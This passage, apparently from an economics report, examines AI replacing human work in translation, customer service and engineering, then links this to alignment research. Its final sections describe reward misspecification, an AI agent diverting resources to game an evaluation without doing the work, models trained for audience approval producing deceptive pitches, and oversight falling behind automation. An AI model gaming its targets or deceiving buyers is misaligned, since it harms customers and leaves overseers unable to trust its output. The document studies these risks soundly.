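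The researchers marked errors by hand in the 24 texts that both groups had edited. They gave 1 penalty point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The score was 100 minus the penalty points per 100 words.

| | Machine output | After the language group | After the technology experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 61.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Machine errors corrected properly | – | 54% | 72% |
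| Machine errors left untouched | – | 37% | 19% |
| New errors introduced | – | 26 | 33 |

The percentages come from the paper's counts of each kind of edit. The language group missed more wrong technical terms, which are hard to notice without knowing the subject. The experts introduced slightly more errors, partly because they changed more.

The experts had a large advantage because the researchers encouraged them to edit abstracts of their own papers, so they already knew what each sentence was supposed to mean. The language group had only four members, not all of them translators, and all the critical errors left after editing were in one text by one of them. The study therefore doesn't show that engineers make better translators, though it does suggest that an agency that replaces a specialist with a cheaper generalist will let more errors through.

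Minder and colleagues also scored all 337 edited texts, including those that only one group had edited, with COMET, software that estimates translation quality. The estimated gain from post-editing was less than one point. Sarti and colleagues found a similar weakness in the software they used, whose scores showed no gain from editing medical texts, although professional raters found large improvements. An agency that relied on such scores could conclude that post-editing was not worth paying for.

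### Would better tools help the editor?

Software can also mark the words most likely to be wrong, so that editors know where to look. Sarti and colleagues tested this on translations of 64 social media posts and medical abstracts, about 8,700 words, from English into Italian and Dutch. Of the 42 professionals they recruited, six made reference edits, 24 edited the texts in the main experiment, and 12 rated a sample of the results.

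For each language, three editors worked without flags, three with flags from a model trained on errors that people had marked in translations, three with flags where the translation system had been uncertain, and three with flags based on what the reference editors had changed.

None of the flags made editors consistently faster. Two thirds of the editors who had flags worked more slowly on medical texts than they did without them, and some took twice as long. The same proportion worked faster on social media posts. Italian editors changed more than twice as much text with flags as without, while Dutch editors changed about a third less.

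The researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, such as inverted numbers or negated statements. Editors with flags changed 16% to 20% more of them than editors without. But most editors said the flags hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and one called them "more of an eye distraction". With only three editors in each group, differences between individuals could account for some of these results.

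If the gain on critical errors is real, the market is likely to neglect it. Editors paid by the word have no reason to want a tool that doesn't make them faster, and clients can't see the errors it prevents.

### Jobs, pay and people leaving

The longest-running evidence on jobs comes from the United States. *Lost in translation* (VoxEU, 2025), by Llanos-Paredes and Frey of Oxford, compares 695 local labour markets after Google Translate became available as a phone app in 2010. Translator employment declined in areas where more people used it, and demand for foreign-language skills in other jobs fell too.

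People might use Google Translate more in places where translators were already struggling for other reasons. To address this, Llanos-Paredes and Frey used an instrumental variable, something that affects translators' jobs only by changing how much people use the app. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one. Both methods supported the main result.

In an essay for the forum Convoco, Frey estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs were created between 2010 and 2023 than would have been expected. The figure is not a count of layoffs.

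Newer systems seem to have affected translators' jobs and pay more than earlier ones did. According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026), translators' share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the average for the economy.

Estimates of how much work online freelance translators have lost vary widely. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a study that found Google Translate reduced routine translation jobs by 13% to 20%. *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that freelance translators took on 9% fewer jobs after ChatGPT's release than a comparison group working in construction design. The *Financial Times* reports that new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost half in the two years after the release. That figure covers a longer period and has no comparison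 group, so some of the fall may have other causes.

Subtitlers have taken some of the steepest pay cuts. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television programmes in Czech, told the *Financial Times* that one large agency used to offer $5 per minute of video and cut this to $1.50 when it switched to post-editing. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, said that checking a machine's work thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating. Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse such work, and that less skilled people are replacing them. Some companies are also dropping the human check.

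Moorkens, Way and Lankford (2025), in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation*, mention similar reports of people leaving, and claims of a shortage of skilled subtitlers. They describe the reports as anecdotal. The pattern resembles Akerlof's lemons more than anything in the markets for images and books does, since buyers can't judge the work and the better producers say they are leaving. But a shortage of good subtitlers should eventually push pay up, if viewers complain or cancel. Moorkens and colleagues note that high-quality translators are still in demand at the expensive end of the market.

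Surveys of the wider profession have had mixed results. Girletti and Lefer cite a 2025 European survey in which 23% of freelancers were considering leaving translation, and a 2024 survey in which about 70% of respondents said their rates had risen or stayed the same. In Belgium, average agency rates have hardly changed since 2018, so inflation accounts for much of the fall in their real value.

Moorkens and colleagues think translators' dislike of post-editing has less to do with the technology than with how agencies impose it. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly says that agencies treat the machine's draft as nearly finished and expect the translator only to "fix" it.

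### Translation that nobody would have paid for

Most machine translation probably replaces no human work. The European Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) reports that eTranslation, the weakest of the three systems in the French test, handled 763.5 million pages in 2024. To translate that much, each of the 1,944 staff in the Commission's translation department, managers included, would have had to complete more than 1,000 pages a day, every day of the year.

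Suppose a small shop could earn an extra €20 by offering a 1,000-word product page in Spanish. It wouldn't pay a translator €100 or a post-editor €60, but it would pay a few cents for machine translation. The result would be worse than a person's translation, but otherwise the page wouldn't be translated at all.

Trade on eBay gives the best evidence that imperfect translation has value. In 2014 eBay added a system that translated foreign-language posts in real time, according to ITIF's *AI-driven machine translation increased eBay's international trade by 18 percent* (2018). *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) examines the system's effect on eBay's exports, including American sales to Spanish-speaking Latin America. The published version reports a 10.9% rise in exports, down from 17.5% in the working paper on which ITIF based its headline.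 The effects varied in a way consistent with the system having made it easier to search across languages.

That system was far weaker than today's, but it still helped, probably because shoppers can look at the photographs and need only a rough idea of the text.

Cheaper translation can also create work for people. In 2023, Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported that a machine draft checked by a human cost about 40% less than ordinary translation, and that customers had more documents translated as a result.

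### Where mistakes are costly and hard to see

Moorkens and colleagues suggest matching the level of automation to a text's value, its risk and how long people will use it. A social media post needs little care, while hospital instructions and lists of ingredients in medicines need close human oversight.

Buyers won't necessarily apply that rule. At the Belgian rate, post-editing a patient's 200-word discharge instructions would cost €12. A hospital that skips the check saves the €12. If the dose is wrong, the patient bears most of the harm and may blame the illness rather than the translation.

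Asylum claims are harder still. The official can't read what the applicant said, and the applicant may not be able to read the translation that the official relies on. If the translation gets a date wrong, the applicant's story may seem inconsistent without either of them knowing why. Many applicants also speak languages with little training text, and Briva-Iglesias and Dogru note that conventional machine translation does poorly in these languages.

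In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a federal drugs case in Kansas, a state trooper had used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. It translated "Can I search the car?" into Spanish that literally meant "Can I find the car?" The judge ruled that the driver hadn't clearly consented and threw out the evidence. The error came out because a defence lawyer had a strong reason to check the exact words, and most patients and many asylum applicants have nobody to do that for them.

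## Is the loss of quality temporary?

The loss can be temporary if someone notices it and has a reason to act. Firms may rehire people, AI models may improve until they do the work as well as people did, or buyers may go back to human work. All three outcomes are plausible for the build quality of a car, but much less so for the translation of a patient's discharge instructions.

### Firms that changed course

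In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, said its new AI assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfied customers as well as human agents did, according to FF News' *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*. In 2025 Klarna began hiring human agents again so customers could always reach a person. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had "probably over indexed a little bit" on cutting costs, according to Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025).

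Klarna did not go back to its old system, though. CX Dive reported that when Klarna announced the hiring, the assistant still handled two thirds of inquiries, and customer service costs per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years. By November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 agents, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). Accounts of customer satisfaction conflict. Klarna reported that it held steady, while Careerminds' *AI-led layoffs* (2026) states that it fell sharply but gives no figure.

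In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, but it later withdrew the cuts. The bank had said that a new voice bot on its enquiries line had reduced calls to staff. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, calls were rising, and the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal.

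In August the bank told Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologised and let the 45 stay, move within the bank or leave with a payment. The bank had misjudged its workload, but it didn't say the bot had served customers badly. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring* had reported 90 planned job cuts, including jobs answering online chats, so the reversal covered half of them.

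Ford is the best example of quality recovering. In June 2026 it said it had added 350 experienced engineers over the previous three years because its automated quality systems weren't giving the results it wanted. Charles Poon, a vice president, said Ford had mistakenly thought that AI and its existing design requirements would be enough to produce a good car. The engineers now look for faults before parts reach the factory, reprogram the AI tools and train younger staff. According to SupplyChainBrain's *Ford's AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire 'Gray Beard' Engineers*, Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in JD Power's survey of the first three months of ownership.

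Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in America, which its chief operating officer attributes to older vehicles. The company also reorganised its engineering and quality teams in 2023, so the engineers may not deserve all the credit.

Many headlines said that Ford had rehired people it had replaced with AI, but Ford did not go that far. It told Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, that it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent", though other reports say many were former employees. Poon was vague about why experienced engineers had left, according to The Next Web (2026). Ford still uses the AI tools.

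### What rehiring surveys measure

Two widely quoted surveys suggest that reversals are common. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox*, based on more than 2,000 hiring managers, reports that three in ten employers cut jobs after adopting AI and later restored them. Careerminds surveyed 600 human resources staff who had made layoffs in the past year. Among firms that had cut jobs because of AI, 36% had refilled more than half of those jobs and another 33% had refilled between a quarter and a half. Robert Half is a recruitment agency, and Careerminds sells career services for laid-off workers and software for planning staff cuts, so both benefit if employers think hasty AI layoffs are a mistake.

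Robert Half's figure is also ambiguous, but it is probably a share of the firms that cut jobs because of AI, not of all employers. Huxiu's *上头AI裁员的老板里，超过一半都后悔了* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives it as 32% of the firms that made such cuts. If three in ten of all employers had cut and restored jobs, and only 32% of those that cut jobs restored them, more than 90% of employers would have cut jobs because of AI. That is hard to believe, since only 20% of the 321 customer service leaders surveyed by the research firm Gartner had reduced headcount, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026).

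Careerminds reports in its headline that 75% of organisations found AI layoffs cost more than they saved, but in its own figures 31% lost money, 42% broke even and 27% came out ahead.

Firms also restore jobs for reasons unrelated to quality. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* reports that 38% of hiring managers in Robert Half's Canadian survey said AI had needed more human oversight than they expected, and the same share said business had grown. Some firms never had a working replacement. Many companies blamed AI for layoffs they made to save money, according to the research firm Forrester, cited by Huxiu.

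### The reversals that don't happen

A firm reverses course when it regrets the change, but it can profit from a change that hurts its customers. The phone company in the earlier example saved $4 per contact, bore $3 of the loss and left customers with the other $7. It would not regret the change, and its chatbot would be counted as a success in a survey. Careerminds found that 21% of firms had replaced the roles fully with no operational problems. Some of those firms probably replaced people because the AI could do the work, and others may have customers who lost out without complaining.

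Even a firm that regrets the switch may not go back. Suppose the phone company cut staff to save $4 per contact, then finds that the chatbot costs it $4.50 per contact in lost customers. Its old agents already knew the job, but a new one costs $6,000 to recruit and train and handles 6,000 contacts before leaving, which adds $1 per contact. Going back would therefore cost $5 per contact to avoid a $4.50 loss, so the company keeps the chatbot.

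Counts based on news reports have the opposite problem, because firms don't always announce reversals. Bussewitz (2026), in an Associated Press guide for laid-off workers who are asked to return, writes that it is hard to know how common reversals are. An executive at a testing company told her that shareholders may have liked the original cuts, which gives managers a reason to rehire quietly.

The jobs that return may also be worse. Klarna tried a system in which remote agents log on when there is demand, as ride-hailing drivers do, and named students and people in rural areas as possible recruits. Forrester predicts that half of AI-attributed layoffs will be quietly reversed, with some of the work going offshore or to lower-paid workers. Customers with a hard problem would then reach a person again, but that person might have less experience or less reason to take care. Klarna's agents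 may be good, but none of these reports compares their work with that of the people they replaced.

Some skills don't come back. In May 2026 Syndio, which makes software for pay decisions, laid off several people and gave others more demanding jobs. Its chief executive wrote in Fortune (2026) that it rehired one of the people it had laid off, a labour economist, in August, but by then several people it had expected to keep had resigned. In the Careerminds survey, a third of respondents said their firm had lost critical skills.

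### Better models and the choice not to pay for them

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

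The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, though a consistent error in the human times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a tenfold rise does not represent the same improvement at every length.

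If quality fell because AI couldn't do the job, progress at this pace may well restore it. In the earlier two-product example, when AI quality rose at no extra cost, every buyer of human work switched to AI and nobody was worse off. Cheap models are improving too, and Amazon's Ergo already beats Anthropic's previous-generation model on Amazon's main test. As good answers become nearly free, even a firm that bears little of the loss from bad ones will often upgrade.

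Some losses of quality come from company policy rather than the AI model. A company that won't let its chatbot grant refunds has no more reason to allow them when the software improves, because refunds still cost the same amount.

Human checking doesn't get cheaper as fast as AI does, and better models weaken the reason to pay for it. Suppose a hospital can have a machine translation of discharge instructions checked for €12, and a check catches every error. If a serious error does €5,000 of harm and the hospital bears a tenth of that, it will pay for checks only while more than 2.4% of translations contain a serious error.

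| Machine's serious error rate | Hospital's expected loss without a check | Does it check? | Average harm per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €25 | Yes | €0 |
| 1% | €5 | No | €50 |
| 0.1% | €0.50 | No | €5 |

The machine in the second row makes a fifth as many errors as the one in the first, but patients are worse off because the hospital has stopped checking. Skipping the check is wasteful at any error rate between 0.24% and 2.4%. Below 0.24%, the harm is smaller than the cost of preventing it, and the hospital is right to skip. The loss in this example is therefore temporary, but the error rate has to fall tenfold to cross that range, because the hospital bears a tenth of the harm. If it bore a hundredth, the error rate would have to fall a hundredfold.

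Progress may also be slowest where buyers are least able to judge the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises METR's tests of tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff found none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding, has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. Epoch AI also cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to verify.

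Much of that work is also hard for buyers to verify, but other people can sometimes check what buyers can't. For example, a bilingual doctor can correct a translation that a patient can't judge, and developers can train models on those corrections.

### Buying human work back

Buyers can return to human work only if someone still sells it, which takes enough customers to cover fixed costs and enough people who know how to do it. Ford found its engineers because it and its suppliers had trained them years earlier. Suppliers lost those who moved to Ford, so the industry as a whole gained fewer than 350 engineers.

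Surveys suggest that firms are cutting back on beginners. In Careerminds' survey, 31.5% of respondents said AI layoffs had hit entry-level roles hardest, and 15.6% said mid-level ones. In Robert Half's survey, 35% of hiring managers said they were putting more emphasis on experienced staff than on entry-level ones. Robert Half also says AI is taking over tasks that beginners used to learn on, such as data entry, basic analysis and customer service. Both surveys rely on managers' accounts of their own firms rather than hiring counts, and neither separates the effect of AI from that of a weak job market.

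If firms do stop training beginners, they may not notice the effect for years. Imagine a trade with 10,000 experienced workers, who train for five years and then work for 30. About 333 retire each year, and 333 newly trained people replace them. Suppose every firm stops taking trainees for five years. During that time the number of experienced workers stays the same, because people already in training keep qualifying. Over the next five years it falls to about 8,300, even though firms are training again, because the new trainees haven't yet qualified.

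A firm can't stop the people it trains from leaving for a rival, so each firm would rather hire people trained elsewhere, which works only while other firms keep training them.

Whether a shortage of trained people would hurt buyers depends on how good AI is by then. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100,000-fold in five years. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but for tasks with checkable answers, the shortage may never matter. AI assistants also helped the least skilled support workers most, so beginners may need less training before they are useful.

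The shortage would matter more for judging and correcting AI's work. At Commonwealth Bank, Kathryn Sullivan and her colleagues answered questions that an earlier chatbot couldn't, and the bank used their answers to improve it. The bank then tried to cut 45 jobs, including hers, according to Huxiu. Fox Business' *Ford rehires experienced engineers after AI misses the mark* reports that Ford lost some of its most experienced people before it could use their knowledge to improve its AI tools. Firms that stop training people may therefore also improve their AI more slowly.

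### Where quality is likely to recover

Firms are likely to rehire where they feel the damage soon. Ford gets survey results on cars a few months old and pays for repairs under warranty. Meta, the owner of Facebook, cancelled a second round of AI-related job changes planned for November 2026. Huxiu reports that Meta's internal figures showed 220% more AI-assisted code changes than a year earlier but only 36% more new features and upgrades for users, along with 40% more serious technical and security incidents. A software company sees such incidents as they happen, but a newspaper may never learn that it misquoted someone at a zoning meeting.

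When a firm depends on repeat buyers, the damage from lower quality leads to lost sales, as the theory of reputation predicts. Repeat buyers also give the firm a reason to use model improvements to provide better service rather than to cut costs.

Competitors that still offer the better version let customers see the difference in quality and switch. They also keep training people, which makes it possible to pay for human work again later.

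| Product | How soon does the seller feel a drop in quality? | Do buyers come back? | Can they get the better version elsewhere? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cars | Within months | Yes, after some years | Yes | Likely |
| Bank phone line, waiting times | Within days | Yes | Usually | Likely |
| Bank phone line, wrong answers | Only if customers find out | Yes | Usually, but few know to look | Uncertain |
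| Local news, invented quotations | Rarely | Yes | Often not | Doubtful |
| Translated discharge instructions | Almost never | Patients seldom choose | Yes, but the hospital decides | Doubtful unless models nearly stop making errors |

These entries are judgments, not measurements, and they assume that firms switch to AI at different times. If every bank replaced its phone staff in the same year, a customer who left one would find the same service at the next, so no bank would lose business by not rehiring staff.

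## What has choosing the cheapest AI to do with alignment?

A phone company that judges its chatbot by how few customers reach a person has given it a proxy objective, a measurable target that captures only part of what someone wants. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have worried about such targets for years. Their theory explains how a system tuned to be cheap can get worse at whatever nobody measures, but it explains less about a chatbot that harms customers by doing exactly what the company wants.

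### What happens to the things a target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several things and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one thing eventually means less of another. The robot keeps changing the world to raise its score. If this process ever settles, everything left out of the objective ends up at its lowest possible level. This is because, if something left out were still above its minimum, the robot could cut it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score, so the process wouldn't have settled yet.

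Suppose a support system divides its effort between closing cases quickly, *x*, and finding out what went wrong, *y*, with *x* + *y* = 1. Customers' welfare is √*x* + √*y*, so extra effort on either task helps less the more effort that task already gets. An even split maximizes welfare at about 1.41. If the company rewards only speed, the system puts all its effort into *x*, and welfare falls to 1.

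Early results can be misleading. If the system starts out slow and thorough, at *x* = 0.1, welfare is 1.26. Training it for speed raises welfare until *x* reaches 0.5. At 0.9 welfare is back to 1.26, and it keeps falling from there. A manager who checked customer surveys only during the first half of training would think speed was an excellent target.

The loss in this example is limited because *y* can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that losses have no limit under two conditions. The first is that, for any level of welfare, however low, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. This holds, for example, if the value of an extra unit of each thing shrinks towards zero relative to the resources it uses. The second is that something outside the objective can fall low enough.

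Suppose we replace the welfare formula with −e^(−*x*) − e^(−*y*) and let *y* go below zero, as it might if a chatbot made problems worse instead of ignoring them. The even split now gives −1.2, while *x* = 3 and *y* = −2 gives −7.4, and *x* = 6 and *y* = −5 gives −148. How far welfare can fall depends largely on what the AI has the authority to do. A chatbot that can only quote the refund policy does limited damage, but one that can cancel contracts can leave customers much worse off than having no chatbot.

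A target can also do a lot of damage when it is only slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves this for a case where the reward gives a little credit for a step towards the goal as well as for the goal itself. Suppose a designer gives a chatbot 100 points for solving a problem and, only as encouragement, 5 points for each minute of a promising conversation. After solving one problem, the chatbot needs another 200 minutes to get the next conversation to the promising stage. Solving problems then earns about half a point a minute, while keeping one customer talking forever earns 5.

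Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The system can leave everything outside its objective as it found it, which is hard to arrange when nobody has a full list of what matters. Or people can keep changing the objective as conditions change. In the speed example, the company would reward speed only until *x* reaches 0.5. This works as long as the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to react. If the system might waste resources, the only plan that guarantees no loss is to switch it off immediately. The company also has to notice that *y* is falling, which a containment rate doesn't show.

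Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare an AI's reward to a contract that can't cover everything. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise links faulty rewards to the economics of hiring people whose actions an employer can't fully see. In Hart and colleagues' prison model, the contractor cut the quality that nobody could write into the contract, but it knew what it was cutting. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI developers can't be sure what a system is optimising for, because their training methods make its goals opaque.

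### An obedient AI can still do harm

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person who sets the AI's target is also harmed when the target is wrong. A company that replaces its support staff with AI may set a target that suits the company very well but harms its customers.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Direct alignment concerns whether an AI system accomplishes its operator's goals, and problems with it call for more reliable ways of building systems. Social alignment concerns the system's effects on larger groups or on society, including harm to outsiders. Problems of this kind usually come from conflicts between what is good for one party and what is good for the group, so they call for governance, such as enforcing existing rules on the companies that build and run AI and writing new rules for the systems themselves.

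The containment example could be either kind of problem, depending on how much business the company loses when a problem goes unsolved. Making it hard to reach a person saved the company about $5.56 for each extra unsolved problem. If each one costs the company an average of $8 in lost business, the containment target hurts the company as well as its customers, and a better target would help both. If the average is only $2, the company gains from the target, and its engineers could improve the chatbot's direct alignment without helping the customers who gave up.

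Better direct alignment can even hurt customers. For example, a customer might inherit a contract with a discount that a salesman promised by phone. A poorly controlled chatbot might say that the discount probably still applies, while one that reliably follows the company's script will reply that the charges match the plan.

Direct alignment still matters for companies that want to treat customers well. A hospital that wants careful translations needs a system that translates carefully even when nobody checks its work, because the hospital's good intentions can't make up for a careless one.

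### Why checking falls behind

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a February 2026 paper by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, builds a theory of the whole economy on the idea that checking AI's work doesn't get cheaper as fast as the work itself.

They arrange tasks by difficulty, *i*, from 0 to 1. Automating a task costs *i*/*K*, where *K* combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Checking the result costs

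*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *S* is the expert's experience, and *t* is how long it takes for a mistake to show. That can be milliseconds for an error in a program's syntax and years for a bad investment. Firms automate a task when doing so costs less than the human wage. They can afford to check it when checking costs less than some budget, *B*.

Suppose the wage and the budget are both 1, experience is 0.4, and mistakes in harder tasks take longer to show, so that *t* = *i*. Checking is then affordable for tasks below 0.4, regardless of computing power.

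| Computing power and knowledge, *K* | Tasks cheaper to automate | Automated and affordable to check | Automated but too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 30% | None |
| 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | All | 40% | 60% |
| 1, and experience falls to 0.3 | All | 30% | 70% |

The last row reflects the shortage of skilled people that follows when AI takes over the work beginners used to learn on.

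Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the difference between the share of tasks AI can do cheaply and the share people can afford to check. They caution that it is only a rough measure of danger. If AI could cheaply do half of all tasks, and people could cheaply check only the other half, the gap would be zero, but nobody would be checking the AI's work.

Much of the theory follows directly from its assumptions. Computing power lowers the cost of automating and doesn't appear in the formula for checking, so more of it is bound to widen the gap once AI can do more than people can check. Wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power are all inputs. The loss of experience follows from assuming that people do less routine work as AI does more of it. Alignment, which the model treats as a number between 0 and 1, drifts downwards by assumption whenever the gap is positive.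 The result, for a constant gap, is that alignment settles at

*T* / (*T* + η × gap),

where *T* is the share of human time that goes into oversight and η (eta) is how fast neglected systems drift. If η is 1 and the gap is 0.6, spending a tenth of human time on oversight keeps alignment at 0.14, and spending half keeps it at 0.45. The model doesn't establish how large η is, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

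The model allows AI to do the checking, but it assumes that an AI checker tends to miss the same mistakes as the AI that made them, and that the resulting penalty is large. It is reasonable to worry about shared mistakes, but the size of the penalty is a guess. The model also counts any check that software can do, such as an automatic test of a program, as ordinary execution rather than verification. So verification depends on scarce human time partly by definition.

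For consumers, the most important assumption is that unchecked AI work adds nothing to what the economy produces, which is too pessimistic. Under this assumption, a chatbot that correctly refunds a double charge would add nothing if nobody had checked it. Hardly anyone checked the machine translations on eBay, and exports rose by about 11%.

The argument about incentives is easier to accept. A firm spends on checking until another dollar would save it less than a dollar in its own costs from damages, insurance or lost reputation. It checks more when it bears more of the harm and when it uses more AI. If nobody makes it pay for failures, its spending on checking drops to the minimum. It also checks less as its AI becomes better aligned, just as the hospital in the earlier example stopped checking translations once the machine made fewer errors. Catalini and colleagues only sketch this argument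 and promise a full version later.

### Do markets select against safety?

Buyers of an AI system can see what it costs and how fast it answers, but much of its safety is hidden from them, like the condition of a used car. They can't easily see how often it will leak a customer's data, invent a fact or mislead someone under pressure, because such failures are rare and people may not recognise them.

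Suppose one model fails seriously once in 1,000 uses and a safer one once in 10,000. After 100 uses, about 90% of the first model's buyers and 99% of the safer model's buyers have seen no serious failure, so neither group has learned much about how safe its model is. If the safer model costs 50 cents more per use, most buyers have little reason to choose it.

Suppose buyers know both failure rates, and each failure costs the buyer $200 and other people $800. The safer model avoids nine failures in 10,000 uses, which is worth 18 cents per use to the buyer and 90 cents to everyone, including the buyer. Buyers would still choose the worse model, even though the safer one's total benefit exceeds its extra price. Better information would lead them to choose the safer model only if they also bore more of the harm, in this example more than about 56% of it.

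Some buyers can judge safety quite well. A bank with a million chats a month would see about 1,000 failures with the worse model and 100 with the safer one. If a developer sells the same model to banks and to corner shops, the banks' complaints protect the shops too. Buyers also notice and pay for some results of alignment work, such as a system that follows instructions, stays polite and makes fewer obvious mistakes. The market probably neglects failures that are rare, hard to recognise, or harmful mainly to people other than the buyer.

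Catalini and colleagues expect competition between developers to make this worse. If alignment work slows a developer down, and developers care about staying ahead of each other, each will do less of it than if they all decided together. This argument assumes that alignment work slows developers down, which is doubtful for the parts that customers like.

### Training AI to win customers

A laboratory experiment gives some idea of what competition for buyers does to a model. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article, and GPT-4o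 mini, playing 20 people with different personalities, chose between them.

El and Zou then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. A second version of the training also taught the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou instructed the models throughout to stay truthful. They then used GPT-4o to check for harmful content in the models' messages about products, candidates and articles that weren't in the training data.

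The table gives the results for the version with comments. The gain is the trained model's share of choices against the original model, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task, and the harmful content | Qwen: gain in points | Qwen: harmful messages | Llama: gain in points | Llama: harmful messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% to 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% to 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% to 6.4% |
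| Elections, populist rhetoric | 3.0 | 26.7% to 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media, disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% to 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% to 5.5% |
| Social media, encouraging unsafe behaviour | 7.5 | 1.6% to 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% to 1.4% |

Harmful content rose in nine of the ten cases. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell by more than a quarter. In one typical failure, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone.

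The figures in the abstract sound more dramatic, partly because it pairs some results that don't belong together. The 6.3% increase in sales and the 14% rise in deceptive marketing come from two different ways of training the same model. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increase in disinformation. The percentages also describe small numbers, as the 14% rise is from about 23 misleading pitches out of 1,024 to about 27.

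Four extra misleading pitches can't explain why Llama's share of the choices rose by nearly 6 points. Most of the gain must have come from better writing, and the falsehoods came along with it. Qwen's sales results fit this reading, since its misrepresentation rose by 40% while its sales hardly improved. El and Zou compared the trained models with the originals, so some of the harm may come from extra training of any kind rather than from competition.

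El and Zou also showed human participants pairs of pitches for the same product, and the participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56%). This suggests that the gain in persuasion carries over outside the simulation. But nobody in the experiment received the product. A real customer whose silicone case turned out to be plastic could return it and leave a bad review, which would give the seller a reason to retrain the model. The experiment therefore resembles a market for credence goods, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after buying them. Its social media task is the most realistic in this respect, because few people who read a post about a bombing check the number of deaths.

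### Can prices discipline a misaligned AI?

Markets might also push AI towards useful work. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), published in November by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines when they would.

In Pinter's model, a firm installs AI capacity and gives an AI agent control of it. The agent cares about the firm's profit but also about its score on an unauthorised task, such as passing an evaluation without doing the work. It can divert part of the capacity to raising that score, and the owner can't stop it.

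Diversion tends to limit itself. When agents throughout the economy divert more, there is less useful AI work, so firms want fewer employees to work alongside it, and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which gives an agent that cares at all about profit a stronger reason to return to it. If the agent's interest in the score is weak enough, it diverts nothing and does its job despite having the wrong goals, because the job is more profitable.

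Shared risk weakens this discipline. In the model, the more capacity agents divert, the more likely a disaster that destroys part of everyone's income. This risk lowers the expected profit from useful work but not the value of the score, so agents that expect others to divert capacity divert more themselves. The effect would disappear if a disaster reduced the value of the score by the same proportion as profits.

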